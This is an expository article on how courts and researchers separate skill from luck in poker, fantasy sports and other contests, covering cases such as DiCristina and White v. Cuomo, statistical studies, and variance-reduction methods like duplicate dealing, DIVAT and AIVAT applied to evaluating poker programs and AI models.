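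DeRosa also questioned the data, because some accounts might have belonged to computer programs or cheats. In addition, Heeb had put players with very few hands into the lowest skill group, although some of them might have been good players who quit after an unlucky start. Heeb replied that such players are nearly always weak and that his method gave them little weight because they had played so little. Weinstein was satisfied with these answers.

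### Reversal on appeal

In *United States v. DiCristina* (2013), three Second Circuit judges decided the appeal on the wording of the Act. They held that it defines an illegal gambling business by three conditions: the business breaks state law, at least five people run it, and it either operates for more than thirty days or takes $2,000 in a single day. The Act's nine examples of gambling follow the words "includes but is not limited to", so the judges saw no reason to exclude games that differ from those examples. Nobody disputed that poker was gambling under New York law or that the club was big enough, so the judges ordered the lower court to reinstate the conviction.

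The appeal judges did not need to decide whether Heeb's statistics were right. Apfel (2013), in *Second Circuit Reverses Judge Weinstein's Decision in DiCristina, Authorizing Poker …*, explains that, under their reading, it does not matter whether skill or chance predominates. He adds that Weinstein's approach would have required a separate and unpredictable inquiry for every new game. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *DiCristina v. United States*. Weinstein's ruling on poker therefore has no legal force, but no appeal judge rejected the evidence behind it.

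### Fantasy sports in New York

Statistics had more influence on a 2022 decision about fantasy sports. Entrants in these contests pay a fee and pick an imaginary team of real athletes, often within a fixed budget. They score points for what those athletes do in real matches, and the top scorers win prizes that the organiser sets in advance. New York's legislature authorised the contests in 2016, and opponents sued because the state constitution prohibits most gambling.

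Two lower courts applied the "material degree" test and ruled that fantasy sports are gambling, reasoning that entrants don't control how the athletes perform. New York's highest court reversed them by four votes to three. In *White v. Cuomo*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote that the state constitution doesn't forbid skill-based contests for fixed prizes if the entrants have substantial influence over the result. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, which represented FanDuel, the court rejected the "material degree" test and asked whether skill or chance dominates. Rose (2022), who had predicted the opposite result, writes in *New York Court Changes Definition of Gambling* that the decision brought New York into line with almost every other state.

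DiFiore relied on studies of how skilled players perform. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that teams picked by skilled players beat randomly generated ones more than 80% of the time. By Heeb's formula, an 80% win rate corresponds to a skill share of 60%, so fantasy sports would pass his test.

A random team is a very weak opponent, though. Someone who knows which athletes are injured would beat it often, but might have little advantage over other people who also know. Heeb's comparison of better and worse poker players is closer to a real contest, although it too depends on the groups he chose. The 80% figure is strong evidence that knowledge helps a great deal compared with choosing blindly, but much weaker evidence about whether skill or luck decides which of two ordinary entrants will win.

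The burden of proof also helped the fantasy sports companies. Their opponents had to show beyond reasonable doubt that the law was unconstitutional, and DiFiore explains that courts accept the legislature's view of the facts when the matter is fairly debatable, so the studies only had to provide reasonable support for that view. In *DiCristina*, too, the side arguing for skill would have won if the evidence had been evenly balanced. If the burden had been reversed, the same statistics might not have been enough in either case.

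The dissenting judges thought measuring skill was irrelevant. In the passage quoted by the New York Appellate Digest (2022), they argue that betting on how many touchdowns a player will score is gambling, and that combining several such bets is still gambling. Sports bettors can be skilful too, so on this view proof of skill wouldn't help the companies.

### India's ban on games played for money

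Indian law used to depend heavily on the distinction between skill and chance. SoloAzar, a gambling news site, describes a 1957 case in which India's Supreme Court held that the constitutional freedom to carry on a trade does not extend to gambling, which it treated as a matter of chance. Companies offering online rummy and poker could then defend their business by arguing that these are games of skill.

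The argument worked for a time in the High Courts of Tamil Nadu and Karnataka. Both states changed their laws in 2021 to ban online games played for money, and the courts struck the changes down. SCC Online (2026) reports that the courts ruled the states had no power to prohibit games of skill just because people played them for stakes. Tamil Nadu passed another law in 2022, which simply listed poker and rummy as games of chance, according to the Supreme Court Observer.

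India's parliament then passed a nationwide ban on all online games played for real money, however much skill they involve, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*. The Act took effect on 1 May 2026.

Later that month the Supreme Court overturned the two High Court rulings. Its main holding was that players who stake money on the uncertain outcome of a game are betting and gambling, whether the game depends on skill or chance, according to *Supreme Court*, a summary by the tax consultancy A2Z Taxcorp. In a second judgment that day, which Bar and Bench's *All in* discusses, the court rejected the companies' skill argument in a tax dispute. In October the court refused to reconsider the ruling on the state bans, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions*.

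Evidence like Heeb's is useless under this rule. Even a chess match has an uncertain outcome if the players are close in strength, so a bet between them would count as gambling even though chess has no dice or cards.

The companies have also challenged the 2025 Act. In August 2026, Outlook Respawn (2026) reported that a panel of three Supreme Court judges had told both sides to complete their written arguments before a final hearing. One question before the court is whether parliament acted arbitrarily in treating games of skill and games of chance alike.

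## How much of a result is skill?

Courts that ask whether skill or chance predominates have no agreed way to measure either. Potter van Loon and colleagues tried to measure both in online poker and concluded that skill dominates after about 1,500 hands. Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler concluded that poker depends mainly on luck. Both conclusions can be right because they apply to contests of different lengths.

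### Persistence in 456 million results

Potter van Loon and colleagues tested whether players' results persisted from one period to the next, the same sign of skill that Heeb, the defence expert in *DiCristina*, had found. They bought records of 76.9 million hands of no-limit hold'em from one website, covering October 2009 to September 2010. With about six players per hand, that comes to 456 million individual results from more than 600,000 accounts. They added back the website's commission and split the year in half. They then sorted the 36,570 players with at least 1,000 hands in the first half into ten equal groups by win rate. The second column of results covers those who kept playing.

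| Group by first-half win rate | First half (bb/100) | Second half (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | +32.7 | +5.1 |
| Second tenth | +17.2 | +6.1 |
| Fifth tenth | +4.1 | +4.5 |
| Ninth tenth | −14.7 | 0.0 |
| Bottom tenth | −36.1 | −5.9 |

(Most groups made money in the second half, apparently because people who play a lot are better than the occasional players they meet.)

In the second half, the top tenth stayed ahead of the bottom tenth by 11.0 bb/100, which is more than twelve standard errors from zero, so poker isn't pure chance. But that gap was only about a sixth of the 68.8 in the first half, and the top tenth fell slightly behind the second tenth.

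### Regression to the mean

The top tenth lost most of its lead because it contained lucky players as well as good ones. In the second half, these players were as skilled as before, but their luck was only average. This is regression to the mean, and it happens whenever someone picks out extreme results from noisy data, even if no player has got better or worse.

How far a group falls back depends on how much of the original spread was luck. Suppose players' expected results have variance *V* across the population, and a single hand has standard deviation σ. After *n* hands, luck contributes a variance of σ²/*n* to each player's average. The share of the variance in results that comes from skill is then

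$$\text{skill share} = \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2/n}.$$

The same fraction of a player's lead should persist. Luck in one half is independent of luck in the other, so only skill connects a player's two averages.

Potter van Loon and colleagues fitted a line predicting each player's win rate in the second half of the data from their win rate in the first, and its slope was 0.167. If one player's win rate was 10 bb/100 higher than another's in the first half, it would be expected to be about 1.7 bb/100 higher in the second. First-half win rate explained 2.2% of the variance in second-half win rate.

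The 2.2% figure understates skill's share of the results, even for this sample, because luck affects both the record used for the prediction and the result being predicted. If both halves are equally noisy, the explained variance is the square of the skill share. The square root of 0.022 is about 0.15, so skill accounted for roughly 15% of the differences between these players' half-year results. That agrees with the slope and with the sixth of the gap that survived.

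Ranking players by plain win rate makes the problem worse, because it favours short records and reckless play. A player who wins 50 bb/100 over 1,000 hands ranks above one who wins 40 bb/100 over 100,000 hands, although the longer record is far better evidence of skill. Potter van Loon and colleagues therefore also ranked players by win rate divided by its standard error. Under the plain ranking, 13.6% of the players in the top tenth in the first half of the data were in the top tenth again in the second half, and 12.3% were in the bottom tenth. Chance alone would put 10% in each. Under the adjusted ranking, the figures were 20.7% and 5.4%.

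### Pooling and correcting for error

Luck mostly cancels out when results are averaged over a large group. Potter van Loon and colleagues sorted the players into a hundred groups by first-half win rate and pooled each group's hands, which gave the average group about 2.1 million hands in the first half and 1.0 million in the second. First-half win rate explained 66.7% of the variance in second-half win rate across these groups, compared with 2.2% across individual players, even though the players and hands were the same.

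Describing each group as a hypothetical player with a very long record is a little misleading. First-half results decided who went into which group, so the lucky players ended up together and their luck didn't cancel out in that half. The top tenth in the table above is also a pooled group, and it still lost most of its lead. Pooling makes a group's later average easy to predict, but the prediction has to include the fall back towards the mean.

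To estimate how the players' true abilities in the two halves were related, Deming regression allows for error in both win rates and calculates the slope that error-free win rates would have. Ordinary regression gives a line that is much too flat, because it treats the first-half win rate as an exact measure of skill even though that win rate is mostly luck.

The corrected slope for the full sample was 1.392, which taken literally means the gaps between players widened by 39% in six months. Potter van Loon and colleagues think the figure is inflated because players have limited budgets. Someone who loses early may run out of money and stop, so no later hands dilute the bad start. To remove this effect, they compared each player's first 1,000 hands with the next 1,000, and did the same with 5,000 and 10,000. The uncorrected slopes for win rate were between 0.066 and 0.152. After correction,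 all six slopes (three sample sizes, each with the plain and the adjusted measure) were between 0.86 and 1.11.

A slope of 1 means that true differences between players persist in full. The players' skill was therefore close to constant, and nearly all of the apparent fading came from luck in the measurements. The correction doesn't help forecast a particular player's results, because a forecaster has only the noisy record. For that purpose, the flatter, uncorrected line is still the right one.

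### How long skill takes to show

Potter van Loon and colleagues used the same 75% criterion as Heeb to find the point at which skill predominates. They took the best 1% and the worst 1% of players by adjusted first-half results, drew hands at random from each group's second-half records, and checked which group was ahead. The group that did best in the first half was ahead 75% of the time after 1,471 hands. With the best and worst 10%, it took 6,512 hands.

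The sample-size rule explains the difference. In the second half, the top and bottom 1% of players were 21.2 bb/100 apart, and the top and bottom 10% were 10.1 apart. The first gap is 2.1 times as large, so separating the 10% groups should take about 2.1 squared, or 4.4, times as many hands. Multiplying 1,471 by 4.4 gives roughly 6,500, almost exactly what the simulation found. As with Heeb's figures, the number of hands needed depends on which players the researcher compares.

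### Chess with coin tosses

The Heidelberg economists started with single games and measured how widely players' Elo ratings spread. These ratings rise when a player wins and fall when they lose. If the best players in a game aren't rated far above the worst, skill can't be deciding many of the results.

Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) summarizes a study in which economists analyzed data from more than four million online games. The standard deviation of ratings was over 170 points in chess and at most 30 in poker and in skat, a German card game. The economists then replaced every other chess result with a coin toss to simulate a game that is half luck. The standard deviation fell to 45, still well above that of poker and skat, so they classified both card games as mainly luck.

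A rating gap of *d* points corresponds to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>), counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. For a 30-point gap this is 54%, so a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent has only a small edge in one game. Over 61 games, the better player has a 75% chance of winning more games than the opponent, and over 401 games the chance is 96%. The economists agree that skill prevails in the long run, but put the 75% point at about a hundred games, which would fit a gap of 23 points.

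*Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker* (Lambrecht, 2020) applied the same method to a longer "game" than a single hand: a two-player tournament, played until one player has all the chips. In ordinary Texas hold'em tournaments, the standard deviation was 22.9 points, and a player at the 99th percentile would beat one at the 1st percentile 67% of the time. In "hyper turbo" tournaments, where players start with a third of the chips and have less time to think, the standard deviation was 5.4 points and the strong player would win only 54% of the time. The strong player needs 5 ordinary tournaments or 59 hyper turbos to have a 75% chance of being ahead. Both use the same cards and ranking of hands, but a shorter tournament contains fewer decisions, so the result depends more on the deal.

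There is reason to doubt that 45 points, the figure from the comparison with half-random chess, marks the boundary between skill and luck. A 170-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 73%. If a coin decides half the games, this falls to 61%, which corresponds to a gap of about 80 points, not 45. The extra narrowing probably comes from the rating method. Players start with the same rating, and when results are noisy the best-fitting adjustments after each game are small, so someone with few games stays close to the starting rating. This would also compress the poker ratings.

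More seriously, the 45 points come from a particular set of chess players who ranged widely in ability. Among grandmasters alone, ratings in half-random chess would be much closer together, perhaps closer than in poker. The dividing line would then move even though the rules and the number of coin tosses stayed the same.

### A measure from fantasy sports

In *Luck and the Law*, Getty, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed a measure that works for any contest with winners and losers. They used two seasons of fantasy sports data from FanDuel, which funded part of the research but had no editorial control.

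For each entrant they calculated the share of contests won in the first half of the season, *p*, and in the second half, *q*. Each entrant is then a point on a graph of *q* against *p*. With pure luck, the points form a round cloud centred on one half and one half, and the cloud shrinks as entrants play more games. With lasting differences in skill, the cloud stretches along the diagonal, because good entrants do well in both halves. Getty and colleagues compare its spread in the two directions:

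$$A = \text{average of } \frac{(p+q-1)^2}{2}, \qquad B = \text{average of } \frac{(q-p)^2}{2}, \qquad R^* = 1 - \frac{B}{A}.$$

Both averages give more weight to entrants whose records are less noisy. Luck stretches the cloud equally in both directions, so in a game of pure luck *A* and *B* are about equal and *R*\* is near 0. Skill increases only *A*, so *R*\* approaches 1 as skill accounts for more of the variation.

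They also derive the value to expect. An entrant who wins a share *w* of *n* contests contributes

$$x = \frac{n\,(2w-1)^2}{4w(1-w)},$$

and if the average of *x* over all entrants is *X*, the expected *R*\* is approximately *X*/(1 + *X*). This is the skill share from the poker calculation again, with wins in place of chips: *x* is the variance due to skill divided by the variance due to luck. It grows in proportion to the number of contests, so *R*\* must rise with longer play even if nobody's ability changes.

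In the FanDuel data, *R*\* passed one half once the researchers left out everyone with fewer than about 5 contests in basketball, 20 in baseball, 25 in American football and 40 in ice hockey. Raising the minimum changes the population as well as the length of play. The least active entrants won 48% of their contests on average and the most active 61%. (Entrants tended to quit after a run of losses, so Getty and colleagues ignored everyone's last five contests.)

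As a check, they calculated the probability that each fantasy sport is a game of skill, and found that it converges to 1 when everyone has played enough. This is weaker support than it seems, because the calculation assumes that either every contest is a fair coin toss or the better entrant always wins. If entrants have small but real differences in skill, neither is true, but the results of enough contests will still rule out the coin toss. The check therefore shows that skill exists, which *R*\* had already shown, but not that it outweighs luck.

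### One contest, three answers

To compare these measures, suppose half the players are 30 Elo points better than the other half, and each game pairs a stronger player with a weaker one. The stronger players win 54.3% of their games. The table gives the chance that the stronger player of a pair has won more games, the skill share by Heeb's formula (twice that chance, minus one), and the expected *R*\*.

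| Games per player | Stronger player ahead | Heeb's skill share | *R*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 9% | 0.01 |
| 11 | 62% | 23% | 0.08 |
| 101 | 81% | 62% | 0.43 |
| 401 | 96% | 92% | 0.75 |
| 1,001 | 99.7% | 99% | 0.88 |

(*R*\* needs at least two games in practice, so its first value is only what the formula gives.)

The Heidelberg verdict of "mainly luck" belongs to the top row and Potter van Loon and colleagues' verdict of "mainly skill" belongs further down, so they don't contradict each other. The result also depends on the measure used. Heeb's formula reaches 50% skill after about 61 games, while *R*\* takes about 134. A contest of 101 games is therefore mostly skill by Heeb's formula but mostly luck by *R*\*.

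### Who is playing

The skill share also depends on *V*, the variety of ability among the players. In the equal-sized poker samples, the slope was 0.066 with 1,000 hands in each half. If the players with longer records had been equally varied in ability, the formula would predict slopes of about 0.26 for 5,000 hands and 0.41 for 10,000, but the actual slopes were 0.142 and 0.152. Potter van Loon and colleagues suggest that losing players tend to play less, so those who last for 20,000 hands are more alike in ability, which partly offsets the reduction in luck from longer records.

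Higher stakes may have a similar effect. Lambrecht found a slightly narrower spread of ratings in $60 hyper turbos than in $3.50 ones (4.8 points against 5.4), perhaps because players at higher stakes are more experienced and closer to optimal play.

Even chess can look like a game with a lot of luck. In *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, Jerdee and Newman (2023) measure the gap in ability between two typical competitors in levels, where a player one level above another wins 73% of their games. They estimate a gap of 1.17 levels for a sample of online chess players and 1.01 for professional basketball teams. Under their model, the stronger side of a typical pair wins about 76% of the time in chess (ignoring draws) and 73% in basketball. The gap between a chess beginner and a grandmaster is far more than 1.17 levels, but they rarely play each other.

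Jerdee and Newman also tried to estimate what share of games are effectively coin tosses, the mixture Heeb had assumed. They couldn't determine it for sports and games. Closely matched opponents and pure luck both produce results near fifty-fifty, so an evaluator often can't distinguish them from wins and losses alone.

In *Luck is Hard to Beat*, Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017) compared the spread of points in final football league tables with the spread that luck alone would produce. By their measure, also a skill share, skill accounted for about 80% of the variance in Spain's top division. But after removing an average of 3.2 of the 20 teams each season, they could no longer distinguish the remaining table from a random one. Real Madrid was among the removed teams in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine.

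That doesn't prove the other teams were equally good. Aoki and colleagues removed the teams with the most extreme results, which would narrow the spread even if every result were pure luck, and about 32 games per team is too few to reliably detect small differences. Still, most of the measurable skill in the league came from two or three clubs. Season length also matters. In American professional basketball, the skill share over a season was above 95%, yet the weaker team won about 36% of individual games.

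### Closely matched AI models

Leading AI models have become more alike, which has the same effect on comparisons between them. Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one, rates models on an Elo-like scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the top four models' ratings spanned about 97 points in the previous year's edition and fewer than 25 in March 2026, when Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's, in fourth place, had 1,481.

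A 97-point gap means the better model should win 64% of votes, and a 22-point gap means 53%. If the two models met directly and every vote picked a winner, detecting the larger gap with 80% power would take about 100 votes, and detecting the smaller one about 2,000. By late November 2026 the top ten models were almost as close as the top four had been in March. The first had 1,527 points and the tenth had 1,501, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At that gap, the first model should win only slightly more than half of the votes between them.

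Likewise, a benchmark may have a good signal-to-noise ratio in one group of models and a poor one in another. *Signal and Noise* (2025) rates 30 benchmarks by this ratio, which measures how well they separate better language models from worse ones relative to how much scores fluctuate during training. The study used 375 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and such a varied group is easier to separate than ten leading models of similar strength.

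If leading models were about equally skilled, a comparison between them would look like chance, even if they all did the task extremely well. A low skill share therefore doesn't mean that the models are weak or that their answers are mostly luck. Adding a much weaker model would raise the skill share without changing the others.

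## How can luck be subtracted from a result?

When two poker players are close in ability, luck can take millions of hands to average out. An evaluator can often use fewer hands by measuring some of the luck and subtracting it from the score. The methods range from dealing the same cards twice to AIVAT (the action-informed value assessment tool), which can make one hand as informative as several dozen. They are all forms of variance reduction, which makes an estimate less noisy without changing what it estimates.

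### Dealing the same cards twice

In duplicate dealing, two players play a hand, swap seats and play the same cards again. If A had the pair of aces the first time, B has it the second time. The evaluator averages A's two results, so good cards help both players equally.

Replaying each hand with the cards swapped would remove luck completely from the match between the program that always calls and the one that always raises. The program with the better cards wins 7 small bets, and after the swap the other program wins the same 7, so every pair of hands adds up to zero, which is the correct result.

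Between realistic players, some luck remains. Billings and Kan had two programs, PsOpti4 and PsOpti6, play 400,000 deals of limit hold'em from both sides. If a single hand has standard deviation σ and a player's two results from the same deal have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

The standard deviation was 4.75 small bets for a single hand, so it would be 3.36 for the average of two unrelated hands. For the average of the two plays of a deal, it was 1.64, which implies a correlation of about −0.76 between them. The correlation isn't −1 because the two plays can diverge. If A folds a hand that B would continue with, the remaining cards affect the result of only one play.

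The players also must not remember the first time the cards were played. A person would recognise the cards, which is why the Libratus match needed a second professional at another table. Programs that learn, such as Vexbot, are a problem too, because they may play quite differently after a different sequence of cards.

### Scoring decisions instead of chips

Another approach is to judge the decisions themselves. Billings and Kan's DIVAT (the "Ignorant Value Assessment Tool") compares each player's betting with that of a reference player, who bets more with stronger cards, never bluffs or sets traps, and folds by a fixed rule. For example, when facing a final bet of 2 into a pot of 8, the reference player folds the weakest 2/(8 + 2) = 20% of hands.

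After the hand, when all the cards are known, DIVAT calculates each player's fair share of the pot, which is the probability of winning times the size of the pot, minus what the player has put in. It does this for the actual betting and for the reference betting. The difference is the credit or blame for that round.

In the hand that Alfred lost to Betty on the last card, his pair of kings would have won 76.4% of the time from the flop. Two reference players would have put in one bet each on the flop, but Alfred tricked Betty into betting and then raised, so they put in two each. The extra bet from each player gained him 2 × 0.764 − 1 = 0.53 small bets. On the turn, Betty called a bet that the reference player would have folded to, which cost her another 0.73. The last card then gave her a straight. Alfred bet, Betty raised and Alfred called, as reference players would have done with those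 cards, so neither got any credit for that round. With 0.21 added from the first round, Alfred is credited with a gain of 1.46 small bets on a hand in which he lost 11. A more careful version, which simulates the later betting, gives 1.19.

Billings and Kan's earlier tool, EVAT, compared players with a reference player who could see both hands, so it penalised Alfred for betting a pair of kings against a straight he had no way of knowing about. It also favoured cautious players, because someone who folds early faces fewer situations like this. DIVAT avoids these problems by using a reference player who can't see the opponent's cards. *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) proved that DIVAT is unbiased, which means that its long-run average equals the player's long-run winnings.

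The reference player doesn't have to be very good, since both sides face the same standard. Billings and Kan tried looser and tighter folding rules on a match of 7,030 hands between the expert Gautam Rao and an earlier program, PsOpti1. Their estimate of Rao's advantage stayed between 0.0105 and 0.0134 small bets per hand, although he had finished 0.048 ahead. Even after the correction, the standard error is 0.025, so the match doesn't show who was better. Billings and Kan also think the graph shows Rao learning to exploit the program, which is plausible. But over 2,000 hands the standard error is 0.047, so luck could easily have produced the same curve.

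PsOpti4's true edge over PsOpti6 was about 0.112 small bets per hand. The table shows how many hands it takes for that edge to equal two standard errors:

| Method | Standard deviation (small bets) | Hands played |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 4.75 per hand | 7,260 |
| Duplicate dealing | 1.64 per pair | 1,740 |
| DIVAT | 1.93 per hand | 1,200 |
| Both together | 1.18 per pair | 900 |

Billings and Kan give 870 and 450 "games" for the two duplicate methods, but each game is a pair of hands. When every hand is counted, DIVAT alone does better than duplicate dealing. Combining the two helps less than one might hope because they remove much of the same luck.

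### The AIVAT correction

DIVAT depends on betting rules that experts wrote for one kind of poker. AIVAT can use any estimate of how good a position is. Whenever something random happens with known probabilities, the evaluator adds the average estimated value over everything that could have happened and subtracts the estimated value of what did happen:

$$Y = X + \sum_{\text{random events}} \left( \sum_a p(a)\,v(a) - v(a_{\text{observed}}) \right).$$

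Here *X* is the number of chips won, *p*(*a*) is the probability of outcome *a*, *v*(*a*) is the estimated value of the position after it, and *Y* is the corrected result. A lucky card leads to a position with a higher estimated value than average, so the correction lowers the score.

In a toy game, Ann gets a high or a low card with equal probability and always bets. Bob has no card and can't see hers. If he folds, Ann wins 1 chip. If he calls, she wins 5 chips with a high card and loses 5 with a low one. Bob calls half the time, though the evaluator doesn't know that. A high card is therefore worth 3 chips to Ann on average, a low card is worth −2, and her expected result is 0.5 chips.

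Suppose the evaluator's estimates are right. They average 0.5 over both cards, so the correction is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 after a high card and 0.5 + 2 = +2.5 after a low one. The table also shows what happens with two bad sets of estimates. The four combinations of card and response are equally likely.

| Card and response | Chips won | Right estimates (3, −2) | Exaggerated estimates (10, 0) | Reversed estimates (−2, 3) |
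|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, Bob folds | +1 | −1.5 | −4 | +3.5 |
| High, Bob calls | +5 | +2.5 | 0 | +7.5 |
| Low, Bob folds | +1 | +3.5 | +6 | −1.5 |
| Low, Bob calls | −5 | −2.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Standard deviation** | **3.57** | **2.55** | **3.57** | **5.61** |

The corrected results have the right average even if the evaluator rates low cards above high ones. The estimates are fixed before the deal, so the card that arrives has an average estimated value of Σ*p*(*a*)*v*(*a*). The correction adds this amount and subtracts the estimated value of the card dealt, so it averages zero. This holds for every random event and therefore for their sum. An opponent can influence whether the game reaches a particular deal, but not the odds of the cards in it.

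Bad estimates therefore make the result less precise but don't bias it. Another advantage, which Burch and colleagues point out, is that players can't raise their long-run score by changing their style to suit the evaluator's estimates.

AIVAT also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Good poker programs randomize some of their decisions, so a program may bluff by luck when its opponent has a weak hand. Suppose a program bluffs a quarter of the time with a certain hand and checks otherwise. Against the cards the opponent turned out to have, the bluff is worth an estimated +3 chips and the check −1. The average is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, so the evaluator subtracts 3 chips from the program's result when it bluffs and adds 1 when it checks.

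Finally, AIVAT averages over the private cards that the known player could have held. Bob can't see Ann's card, so he would have done the same whichever one she had. The evaluator can therefore score the hand as 0 when he calls, which is the average of +5 and −5, and as 1 when he folds. Ann's average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.5. The remaining luck comes from Bob's own choice, and the evaluator can't remove it without knowing how often he calls.

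In the GTO Wizard Benchmark, for example, the known player is the benchmark's own program, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the language model's strategy. Provost and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, won 29.1 bb/100 over 5,000 hands. Averaging over the cards the program could have held reduces the win rate to 5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for the program's random choices leaves a loss of 17.8 bb/100, with a standard error of 3.7.

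### How much it helps

In its match against professionals, DeepStack won by 49.2 ± 22.0 bb/100 according to the chip count and 48.6 ± 4.0 according to AIVAT. The two averages nearly agree, as they should if the correction is unbiased. AIVAT also put DeepStack ahead of all eleven players who finished their 3,000 hands, and the lead was statistically significant against ten of them.

The correction also works for tournaments. For DeepStack's 28 freezeouts, Burch and colleagues estimated a player's chance of winning from any point as that player's share of the chips. The correction changed the raw estimate of 50 ± 20% to 59 ± 1.8%.

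Reports of AIVAT's gains use different units, so the table puts several tests on the same scale. If the standard deviation falls to a fraction *f* of its old value, the number of hands needed falls to *f*² of its old value. An 85% reduction in standard deviation therefore divides the number of hands needed by 1/0.15², or about 44. The Pluribus figures come from Kim and Sandholm (2026), *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, which reports that Pluribus lost 7.0 bb/100 in chips but won 4.8 bb/100 after the correction.

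| Test | Fall in standard deviation | Reduction in hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs, correcting for cards only | 18% | 1.5-fold |
| Same programs, full AIVAT with crude estimates | 69% | 10-fold |
| Pluribus against five professionals | 72% | 12-fold |
| DeepStack against professionals | 85% | 44-fold |
| 15 language-model agents (median) | 86% | 54-fold |

(The 44-fold figure may be a little high. DeepStack's overall intervals, ±22.0 and ±4.0, imply a reduction of about 30-fold.)

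Much of the difference comes from the quality of the value estimates. DeepStack's own estimates were much better than the crude ones, which came from a simplified version of poker that didn't distinguish most combinations of cards. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also lists better estimates as a source of lower variance. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game that researchers can solve almost exactly, near-perfect estimates cut the standard deviation from 3.5 chips to 0.006. When Burch and colleagues used the same estimates for a game against an opponent who called and raised at random, the standard deviation fell only from 5.8 to 1.4.

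Knowing a player's strategy matters even more. Kim and Sandholm had the records of Pluribus's hands but not its strategy, so they could correct only for the cards. An existing method that does this reduced the standard error from 8.8 to 8.5 bb/100, while Pluribus's developers, who knew its strategy, reduced it to 2.5. Nobody could correct for the choices of Pluribus's five opponents, which is probably part of the reason the correction reduced the error less for Pluribus than for DeepStack.

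The 54-fold figure comes from Li and colleagues' analysis of 71,439 hands played by 15 language-model agents, for which the reduction in variance ranged from 24-fold to 86-fold. Those agents played against GTO Wizard's program, yet Provost and colleagues say that AIVAT reduces variance in their benchmark only tenfold. They appear to be repeating the general figure that Burch and colleagues gave in 2016, since their own data suggest a larger reduction. GPT-5.4's standard error of 3.7 bb/100 implies a corrected standard deviation of 2.6 big blinds per hand. Even if the uncorrected standard deviation were only 14, as in the Libratus match, the variance would have fallen nearly thirtyfold.

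Without a correction, detecting an edge of 5 bb/100 takes about 1.8 million hands. A 54-fold reduction would bring that down to about 33,000, few enough for one program to play in a test of ordinary size. (Li and colleagues combine AIVAT with a rule for stopping even earlier.)

### How the correction can go wrong

The proof that the correction averages zero assumes that the evaluator chose which events to correct before seeing how they turned out. Suppose Ann's evaluator corrects only for high cards, because those are the lucky hands. The correction then averages half of −2.5, or −1.25, and Ann appears to lose 0.75 chips per hand when she really wins 0.5.

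The evaluator must also fix the value estimates before the game. Suppose Ann plays ten hands and gets six high cards and four low ones. If *d* is the estimated value of a high card minus that of a low one, the correction subtracts *d*/2 from her score for each high card and adds *d*/2 for each low card. The total correction is −*d*, so an evaluator who chooses *d* after the game can give Ann any score.

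Kim and Sandholm did this deliberately with the 10,000 hands that Pluribus played against professionals. They gave every position its own adjustable value and had a computer search for the values that made the results look least noisy. All fourteen players, including Pluribus, then appeared to be winning more than 200 bb/100, with standard errors of 2.5 to 11.3. They cannot all have been winning, because one player's winnings are another's losses. Next, Kim and Sandholm adjusted the values to make each player's result as statistically significant as possible. Depending on the values chosen, the same hands could make the same player look like a certain winner or a certain loser, with every P value below 10<sup>−60</sup>.

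Kim and Sandholm stress that the original Pluribus result was correct, and they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule. But a reader can't detect the problem from the standard error, since the manipulation produces a small one. Evaluators should therefore publish their value estimates, or at least the method for making them, before the match.

Li and colleagues show that the estimates can still be improved during the match using earlier hands, as long as the current hand doesn't affect its own correction. In two tests on Leduc hold'em where the initial estimates assumed the wrong kind of opponent, updating them this way removed 77% to 79% of the extra variance that the initial estimates caused.

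Honest but poor estimates can still add noise, as the reversed ones did in the toy game. One of Kim and Sandholm's models, which learned from only 1,000 hands at a time, raised the standard error from 8.8 bb/100, the figure for counting chips, to 9.9. Giving less weight to hands where the model's estimates were less certain brought it down to 7.5. That means about 27% fewer hands are needed than with counting chips. Kim and Sandholm report a 43% saving, which is relative to the model's earlier 9.9.

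Unequal weights can also introduce bias, because the hands that get more weight may be systematically better or worse for the player. Kim and Sandholm estimated the bias at only 0.3 bb/100 for this model. For two others, their estimate was about 8.0 bb/100, slightly more than the standard error of 7.4.

### Tests without a rulebook

Few tests of AI systems have a deck of cards with known odds. Duplicate dealing is the easiest idea to adapt, because it only requires both systems to face the same conditions. If two systems have standard deviations σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub> and their results on the same task have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

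$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

When two models' scores have equal standard deviations, testing both models on the same problems cuts the variance of the difference between their scores by a fraction ρ, the correlation between the scores. In Wang's example from HumanEval, this pairing reduced the gap needed for significance from 11 points to 8, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

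When a test simulates an environment, both agents can be run with the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They then face the same simulated customers, files and tool failures. But if all the random choices come from one sequence and one agent makes an extra request, everything after that request will differ between the two runs. Giving each customer or tool its own sequence keeps more of the test the same for both agents. Sharing the seed that the language models use to generate text helps much less, because two different models soon write different things.

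A control variate is a more general way to subtract luck. It is a second measurement, *w*, that tends to rise and fall with the result and has a known average, ω. The evaluator replaces the result *X* with

$$X - c\,(w - \omega).$$

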